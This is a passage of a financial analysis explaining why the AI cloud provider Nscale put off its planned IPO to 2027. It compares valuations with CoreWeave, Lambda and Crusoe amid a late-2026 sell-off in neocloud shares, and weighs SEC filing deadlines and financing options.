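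Musk made the same point more bluntly on 25 October, writing that debt markets had nearly stopped funding companies without substantial revenue beyond AI data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius, CoreWeave and Iren Fall More Than 4% in Premarket Trade* (2026). He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" for at least 200 neoclouds. Musk's companies compete for chips and capital, so he is not a neutral observer. His claim about debt markets was too broad, because two weeks later CoreWeave was planning to borrow at least $4 billion in investment-grade loans.

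At the end of October, investors also began to worry about customers. Surprise spending signals from Microsoft and Alphabet (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*) led traders to ask who would pay for new data centres if the largest buyers cut back. This time the selling spread to cloud software companies, with Cloudflare falling 12% and Snowflake 9%. Worries about debt and customers make each other worse, because a neocloud with large debts needs its customers to renew, and lenders charge it more if they doubt that those customers will.

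CoreWeave's results on 10 November briefly calmed both fears. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that the company stopped the slide in its share price by reporting revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, and raising its forecast for the year. Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the company also ruled out new unsecured debt for now. Unsecured lenders are among the first to demand higher interest when they doubt a borrower. One analyst still called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

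CoreWeave's shares rose more than 24% on 11 November and lost most of the gain the next day. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Trading Snapshot Shows 16.8% Stock Loss at $50.75* (2026) reported them down 16.8% at $50.75 during trading on 12 November, which implies a previous close of about $61. Nebius's shares fell 14% after it published its own third-quarter results, according to *Nebius-Quartalszahlen* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *美股新云股Nebius盘前跌幅扩大至20%，CoreWeave下跌13.6%* (2026) reported that they had been down 20% before the market opened.

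The effect of Nebius's results is hard to separate from the effect of the news about Nvidia. Huang's resignation came out on the same day, and Nvidia's shares had already fallen as much as 9% in after-hours trading the evening before. The resignation could have hurt every neocloud that depends on Nvidia, regardless of Nebius's results.

CoreWeave closed that week at $53.13 and fell by about a quarter the next week, to around $40 (*CoreWeave-Aktie nach -24%*, 2026). On 24 November, IREN, a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI computing, fell 15%, compared with 14% for CoreWeave and 13% for Nebius (Moadel, 2026, *IREN Sinks 15%, CoreWeave Tumbles 14% as Neocloud Stocks Backtrack Monday's Rally*). IREN had the least debt of the three, so it should have held up better if investors had been selling only because of debt. By late November they seem to have been selling neoclouds as a group.

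The selling continued on 4 December, when CoreWeave and Nebius were each down more than 10% and IREN more than 7% within minutes of the market opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股新云服务商走低，NEBIUS、CoreWeave跌超10%* (2026).

CoreWeave's shares fell even as its backlog of undelivered contracts grew. In August the company reported a $104 billion backlog, and the stock jumped as much as 16% in after-hours trading. By the third-quarter results the backlog had grown to about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), but the shares were far lower. Nscale would be making a similar case, based on its contracts, to many of the same investors.

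### Other companies that considered a listing

Lambda, a US AI cloud company also backed by Nvidia, is following a path similar to Nscale's. In August 2026 it was in talks to raise up to $3 billion privately at a valuation of $12 billion or more, before a listing in 2027 (Dina, *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*, 2026). By October it was planning to raise up to $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of $14.5 billion, with the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue leading the round (金融界, *出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元*, 2026).

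Between those two reports, Lambda signed a $35 billion contract with Anthropic, which accounts for the whole rise in its backlog from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September. The backlog more than tripled, but the valuation rose only about a fifth from the $12 billion discussed in August. Private investors evidently gave little value to a large contract whose data centres Lambda still had to finance and build. Nscale's contract total doubled after its Anthropic deal, and management may have expected investors to give Nscale more credit for that than Lambda received.

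Crusoe, another AI data-centre company that once mined cryptocurrency, has had an easier time with private investors. In September it raised $3.9 billion at a valuation of $30.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*), three times its valuation of the previous October. Crusoe had met Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley about a possible IPO, according to an Axios report cited in *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026).

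Private investors valued Crusoe at almost exactly what Nscale wanted from the public market, so it could have seemed a reasonable comparison to Nscale's bankers in September. But Crusoe raised the money before the worst of the sell-off, and a private valuation doesn't fall when listed competitors' shares do. Its investors might have offered much less in late November. Neither Crusoe nor Lambda had publicly filed for an IPO by early December, although either could have filed a confidential draft.

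Smaller companies tried to list in 2026. Firmus's attempt failed, as investors who wanted a lower valuation for Nscale had noted. QumulusAI, a neocloud for business customers, chose a direct listing in July (Kerravala, 2026, *QumulusAI's direct listing*). In a direct listing, existing shares start trading without banks first selling new shares to funds. This suits a company that wants a market price more than money, so it would be little use to Nscale.

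The South Korean AI company Elice listed on Seoul's KOSDAQ exchange. CoreWeave and Nebius each fell more than 5% in New York on 20 October, shortly after Elice's debut, according to EconoTimes' *Three AI Computing Stocks Fall in Early U.S. Trading, Led by Nebius* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the debut caused the falls, and a small listing in Seoul is a weak guide to demand for a $3 billion sale in New York.

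None of these cases is a large neocloud IPO that succeeded in 2026. CoreWeave's IPO remains the best precedent, but it came before neocloud shares rose almost fivefold and fell back.

### What the market pays for revenue and contracts

The next table compares CoreWeave with Lambda and Nscale, whose valuations come from private talks. Nebius is a less direct comparison because its market value also includes a self-driving car business and stakes in other technology companies.

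| Autumn 2026 | CoreWeave | Lambda | Nscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | about $23 billion at $40 each (20 November) | $14.5 billion before new money (October) | $16 billion to $19 billion, as investors suggested (October) |
| Yearly revenue | $14.6 billion (third quarter times four) | over $1.5 billion (2026 forecast) | $668 million (third quarter times four) |
| Third-quarter net loss | $709 million | not public | about $672 million |
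| Debt | roughly $38 billion (estimate) | at least one $917 million loan | $5.5 billion |
| Contracted revenue | $132.5 billion | $50 billion | $105.8 billion |
| Revenue multiple | 1.6 | below 10 | 24 to 28 |

Two of the figures for CoreWeave are estimates. The $23 billion value is based on the 575 million fully diluted shares it had at the IPO. It has probably issued more since, and with 700 million shares the value would be $28 billion and the multiple 1.9. The debt estimate is based on its third-quarter net interest expense of $846 million, which would imply about $38 billion of debt at a 9% interest rate, or $42 billion at 8%.

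The gap between the multiples is still very large. A company with 22 times Nscale's revenue and a similar quarterly loss had a market value little higher than the valuation investors suggested for Nscale. But the multiples exaggerate the difference, because they are based only on the value of the shares.

Suppose two neoclouds each have $1 billion of yearly revenue and data centres worth $10 billion. One has no debt, so its shares are worth $10 billion, or ten times revenue. The other owes $8 billion, so its shares are worth $2 billion, or twice revenue. The market values the two businesses equally, but the second looks five times cheaper to an investor who compares only these multiples.

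Counting debt raises CoreWeave's revenue multiple much more than Nscale's. CoreWeave's shares and estimated debt together come to about $61 billion, or roughly four times revenue. Nscale had only about $1.9 billion of net debt in September, so adding it to the top of the investors' range raises the multiple from 28 to just 31. Nscale's multiple is therefore about seven or eight times CoreWeave's when debt is included, compared with more than fifteen times when it is not.

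Debt also helps explain why CoreWeave's shares fell so fast. If its business is worth $61 billion and shareholders own $23 billion of that, a 10% fall in the value of the business cuts the share price by about a quarter. The price could therefore halve even if investors became only somewhat more pessimistic about AI data centres.

Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in how much capacity the companies have delivered. CoreWeave has contracts worth about nine times its current yearly revenue, while Lambda's are worth about 33 times and Nscale's 158 times. A company that has sold far more capacity than it can yet supply should have a high revenue multiple, because its revenue should grow much faster if it builds what it has promised.

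Relative to contracted revenue, however, Nscale was priced much like CoreWeave. CoreWeave's shares were valued at about 17 cents per dollar of contracted revenue on 20 November. The investors' range for Nscale works out at 15 to 18 cents, and Lambda's private valuation at 29 cents. A buyer of Nscale shares would be taking more risk for each contracted dollar than a buyer of CoreWeave's.

However, investors suggested the range in mid-October, when CoreWeave's valuation was considerably higher. At $70 a share, a plausible price for that week, CoreWeave would have been valued at about 30 cents per dollar of contracted revenue. The range valued Nscale at little more than half that, a reasonable discount for a company with so much left to build. By 20 November, CoreWeave's shares had fallen enough to eliminate the discount. To restore it, investors would have had to value Nscale at only about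 $10 billion.

That figure is too rough to treat as a forecast. CoreWeave's price on its worst day may have been too low, and contracts differ in their profit margins and in how easily customers can leave. But the figure does show how quickly a valuation range can go out of date when investors base it on competitors' volatile share prices.

CoreWeave's income statement is somewhat encouraging for Nscale because it shows that a large neocloud can cover its running costs, including the depreciation of its chips. CoreWeave's net loss of $709 million was smaller than its net interest expense, so it made a profit of about $137 million before interest, ignoring tax. But it planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on construction and equipment in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion, so even at this size it depended on new outside funding.

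### The wider market for new shares

Companies raised $161.4 billion through IPOs from January to mid-September 2026, the most since 2021, according to Bloomberg data that 杨 cites. Nscale's difficulties therefore did not come from a general shortage of IPO buyers. 杨 attributes the recovery in IPOs to interest in AI infrastructure, so Nscale was the type of company investors wanted at that point.

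A few giant deals can account for much of the IPO market's total. SpaceX, which listed in the summer, first traded below its $135 IPO price in mid-July, after losing $860 billion in market value in about a month. Shares in the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell below their offer price later that month. These losses probably made some funds more cautious about the price of the next large offering, but the IPO market still reached its highest level in five years.

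The best test of investor demand came in November, when Anthropic went public during the neocloud sell-off. Investors ordered several times as many shares as it was selling, and the banks considered raising the price. The shares opened 36% above the offer price, giving Anthropic a market value of nearly $1.5 trillion. Its filing showed an $8 billion operating loss, according to *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026).

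Investors were therefore willing to buy new shares in a loss-making AI company, and even shares in Nscale's largest contracted customer, in the same month that they drove CoreWeave below its IPO price. If demand disappoints, a company that rents computing capacity can cut back or change suppliers, at least when its contracts end, while the company that owns the chips still has to repay the loans it used to buy them. Funds could bet on growing use of AI through Anthropic without being exposed to that debt.

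Anthropic is an unusual company, though, and its success is weak evidence of how an ordinary IPO would have gone in November. Technology shares were falling generally. Between 8 October and 24 November, the Nasdaq 100, a large-company index with many technology firms, fell by about 14% and the broader S&P 500 by about 7%, according to index levels published with Moadel's reports. That wider decline caused some of the pressure on CoreWeave and Nebius, but both had already lost half their value by 6 November, far more than the market.

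Public investors had become somewhat more cautious about technology shares and were avoiding neoclouds in particular. A recovery in the wider market would help Nscale, but may not be enough unless investors also become more willing to own companies that borrow to buy chips.

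## Why the listing was put off to 2027

Nscale's timetable had already slipped once by the time neocloud shares began to fall. In August, PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that the IPO could come as soon as September. But Nscale did not file publicly until 18 September, and the 15-day wait then ruled out a sale before October. The delay may simply have come from drafting, because Nscale signed its contract with Anthropic and agreed the convertible notes in the four weeks before filing, and its lawyers had to describe both in the prospectus.

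The move into 2027 is harder to explain, because the evidence comes from unnamed people. The Telegraph reported on 10 November that executives were weighing a pause. Reuters relayed this without giving a reason for the pause. Bloomberg's report of 3 December is firmer about the delay than about the new date. According to 东方财富网, Nscale is "considering" an IPO in the first quarter, so March is a working plan. Nscale is not known to have commented publicly on either report.

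Chinese accounts of the December report differ on the cause of the delay. One from 东方财富网 attributes it to investors' shaken confidence in the AI infrastructure boom. A shorter notice from the same outlet, *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026), also cites construction problems at sites in Britain, Norway and elsewhere. Neither attributes these reasons to Nscale, so they may be the reporters' own interpretation.

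### Which explanations fit the dates

The fall in neocloud shares fits the timing of the delay well. CoreWeave and Nebius lost about half their value in the month to 6 November, four days before The Telegraph's report. Funds value a new company partly by comparing it with listed ones, so Nscale's bankers would have had to start from much lower prices than in September. The second wave of selling, after 10 November, took CoreWeave below its IPO price. It gave Nscale a reason to go through with a pause, though it came too late to have prompted the idea.

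A company can still list in a weak market. CoreWeave listed in a falling market in 2025 by cutting its price, and Anthropic sold shares easily in November 2026. Nscale could probably have sold some shares at some price.

The valuation gap helps explain why Nscale put off its listing. CoreWeave's final price was 22% below the middle of its range, but Nscale would have had to accept at least 37% less than its $30 billion target to reach the $16 billion to $19 billion that investors suggested in October. Those figures were above the $14.6 billion valuation of the March round, but mainly because Nscale would have had more shares by then. The price of each share would hardly have risen, if at all, so its owners had good reason to refuse. The investors' range became public three weeks before The Telegraph's report, so the timing fits too. But this explanation is not independent of the sell-off,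 since investors' offers for Nscale depend partly on CoreWeave's share price.

Setbacks at Nscale's sites are a weaker explanation for the delay. Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton became public on the same day as the investors' range, and Wheatley presented it as a threat to the IPO. But the site's power problem was already known. Pratty (2026), in *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*, reported on 13 July that the grid connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027, and Nscale still filed two months later. Waiting until March would not solve the problem either, because Loughton may not get enough grid power until the 2030s.

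The setbacks could still have hurt by making investors doubt the larger projects. When Nscale announced its Series C in March, it described the limit on the market's growth as "not demand, but the ability to deploy capacity and run it reliably". An investor who agreed would see a cancelled site as a worse sign than its share of the contracts suggests. The delay might ease this concern if Nscale can show by March that its Texas data centre is running.

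Another possible explanation is that Nscale had enough money to stay private for longer. It held $3.58 billion at the end of September and expected $1 billion more from Nvidia. This helps explain how Nscale could wait, but it doesn't show why the company would want to. The explanation also became weaker two days after The Telegraph's report, when Nscale told investors that it would need additional financing in 2027. Eastmoney (东方财富网) treats this as a reversal of Nscale's September statement that it had enough money for at least 12 months.

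The SEC's review may also have contributed to the delay. In mid-October Nscale was still answering the regulator's comments, and a company can't sell shares until the review is finished. The SEC publishes this correspondence only after a review ends, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the review held Nscale up. A slow review could explain why Nscale missed October, but not why executives were discussing a pause until the following year.

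Nscale most likely delayed the listing because falling share prices pushed investors' offers below what its owners would accept, and because the September notes gave the company enough cash to turn those offers down for a few months.

### What happens to the filing

Nscale can leave its registration statement on file and amend it when the company is ready to sell shares. The SEC may treat a filing as abandoned if it has not taken effect after nine months, which for Nscale would be mid-June 2027.

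Under Regulation S-X, the SEC's accounting rules, the latest accounts in an IPO prospectus must generally be less than 135 days old when the SEC clears the sale. After a year ends, a company like Nscale has about 45 days before its prospectus must include audited results for that year. Nscale is based in London but filed on the form that US companies use, so these limits should apply to it.

| When the SEC clears the sale | Latest accounts the prospectus needs |
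|---|---|
| Until about 12 November 2026 | First half of 2026 |
| From then until mid-February 2027 | Nine months to 30 September 2026 |
| Mid-February to mid-May 2027 | Audited results for all of 2026 |
| After mid-May 2027 | Audited 2026 results and the first quarter of 2027 |

Nscale filed its amendment on 12 November, about the last day its June accounts were current. The estimates it added for the nine months to September did not extend that deadline, because they were only a few totals rather than a full set of accounts.

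To list in December, Nscale would have had to complete its September accounts, amend the prospectus again, name a price range and hold a roadshow before the market slowed for Christmas. That was possible in mid-November but barely so by 3 December. Nscale had probably given up on listing in 2026 some time before Bloomberg reported the delay.

The rules also help explain why March is the most likely month. Nscale could list in January or early February using full September accounts, which would fit the report that the date might move earlier. After that, it would have to wait for the 2026 audit. Auditing a company that is opening sites in several countries can easily take two months, so March would then be about the earliest realistic date.

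### What the 2026 accounts would add

A March listing would almost certainly require audited figures for 2026, which would let investors check how much the newest data centres earn. If all 50,000 GPUs running by November had operated for the whole fourth quarter at Nscale's third-quarter rate, they would have brought in about $335 million, twice the third-quarter figure of about $167 million. Some started partway through the quarter, so the real number should be lower. A result close to $167 million would suggest that the new chips started earning late or rent for less.

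The accounts would also show whether direct costs, which were $1.35 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, fell below revenue as the new sites filled up.

The notes to the accounts could be just as useful. They should give the interest rate and repayment date of the convertible notes, the amount of the net loss that came from changes in the value of such instruments, and any large purchase commitments. *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weiteres Geld* (Dobler, 2026) mentions chip orders for Anthropic alongside the need for more financing. If those orders are firm, Nscale has less freedom to save cash by building more slowly.

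Nscale's freedom to delay construction matters for the next going-concern test. If Nscale issues its accounts in March 2027, the test would run to March 2028, a period that would include much of the heaviest spending and end shortly before Nscale plans to have up to 2 gigawatts ready at Monarch. In September, managers could address the doubt about Nscale's survival by planning to delay construction. A similar plan in March might keep the company solvent but put its largest contract at risk. KPMG would also have to consider the going-concern question in its audit.

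Waiting therefore gives prospective investors much better information. Strong fourth-quarter revenue could persuade funds to pay more than they suggested in October, but a large interest bill or a new going-concern warning would give them another reason to ask for a discount.

### What the delay has cost so far

Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has introduced a hiring slowdown that will last until the IPO is complete, according to unnamed people whose account 东方财富网 relays. The savings are probably small compared with what Nscale needs. If the company hired 500 fewer people at $250,000 each, it would save $125 million a year, less than half a percent of the $30 billion for the Anthropic campus. The slowdown suggests that managers are worried about cash, but it probably won't solve the problem. It could also make delays more likely if it applies to the engineers who build and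 run the sites.

The delay's larger effect is to hold back the IPO money and the borrowing that would have followed it. The same people said that a listing would give Nscale access to more sources of debt. Lenders are more comfortable with a listed company because it publishes regular accounts and can sell more shares quickly if a project runs over budget. A four-month delay to a $3 billion share sale can therefore hold up a much larger amount of debt.

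This is especially dangerous for Nscale because, according to 东方财富网, Anthropic can end their contract if Nscale fails to obtain financing or fails to bring the project into operation on time. If so, Nscale could lose the contract for lack of money before it missed a construction deadline. The risk depends on the financing deadline, which is not publicly known. A March IPO leaves time to arrange loans if the deadline is in late 2027, but even a short further delay could be serious if it is in the spring.

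Nscale is unlikely to run out of money before March if it limits construction. Its September cash and Nvidia's $1 billion come to $4.58 billion. Six months of operating losses at this year's average rate would use about $560 million, and interest on $5.5 billion of debt at a hypothetical 8% would use another $220 million. That would leave about $3.8 billion. But the Anthropic campus needs an average of $1.7 billion a month from January, so the remaining cash would cover little more than two months of building there, with nothing for other sites.

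The delay has probably also added to Nscale's debt. If Nvidia paid its $1 billion in November as planned, it presumably received notes, because Nscale had not listed. That would bring the debt to at least $6.5 billion, assuming Nscale repaid nothing in the meantime, and a new lender would have to count all of it until the IPO.

### Other ways to raise the money

Nscale could sell more shares privately, as it did in March. If it raised $3 billion at a pre-money valuation of $14.6 billion, the new investors would own about 17% of the company before any notes converted. Nscale would have had to sell a similar stake in an IPO at the valuations investors suggested in October. A private round would avoid the risk of a bad first day of trading, but the investors might demand the right to be repaid first. Nscale also could not use its public prospectus to attract them, because US rules separate private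 sales from a public offering that is under way.

Selling more convertible notes would be quicker, and Nscale would not have to agree on a valuation. But the September buyers expected an IPO fairly soon. New buyers would know the date had already moved, and would probably want a larger discount or more interest. Nvidia supplied $2 billion of the last financing, and Dina reports that it is expected to make fewer such deals after Huang's departure. To raise the same amount without Nvidia, Nscale would need more than twice as much from other investors as it got from them in September.

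Project loans look more promising. On 31 August, Nscale (2026) announced facilities for Ward County and Madison totalling about $3 billion, as much as the company hoped to raise in the IPO. The loans are mostly for GPUs, networking and related equipment. Both facilities received investment-grade ratings with stable outlooks, meaning a rating agency considered the risk of default fairly low. A loss-making company can get such a rating for a project because lenders look mainly at the customer's contract and their own claim on the equipment.

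These loans show that lenders will finance Nscale's projects even when investors disagree about its shares. But Nscale can't simply use the money at Monarch, and a similar loan there would have to be about ten times as large. Lenders would also want Nscale to put in some of its own money first. Anthropic's successful IPO should make them more confident that Anthropic can pay the rent, but it doesn't reduce the risk that Nscale builds the campus late.

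A partner could supply part of that equity. If lenders covered 80% of the $30 billion, the owners would have to find $6 billion. An infrastructure fund that took 49% of the project company would contribute $2.94 billion, almost as much as the planned IPO was meant to raise, and receive nearly half of the rent left after running costs and loan payments. Nscale would need less money and keep control, but its shareholders would own much less of the contract that made the company look valuable in September. Nscale is not known to be looking for such a partner, and any fund it negotiated with would know how badly it needed the money.
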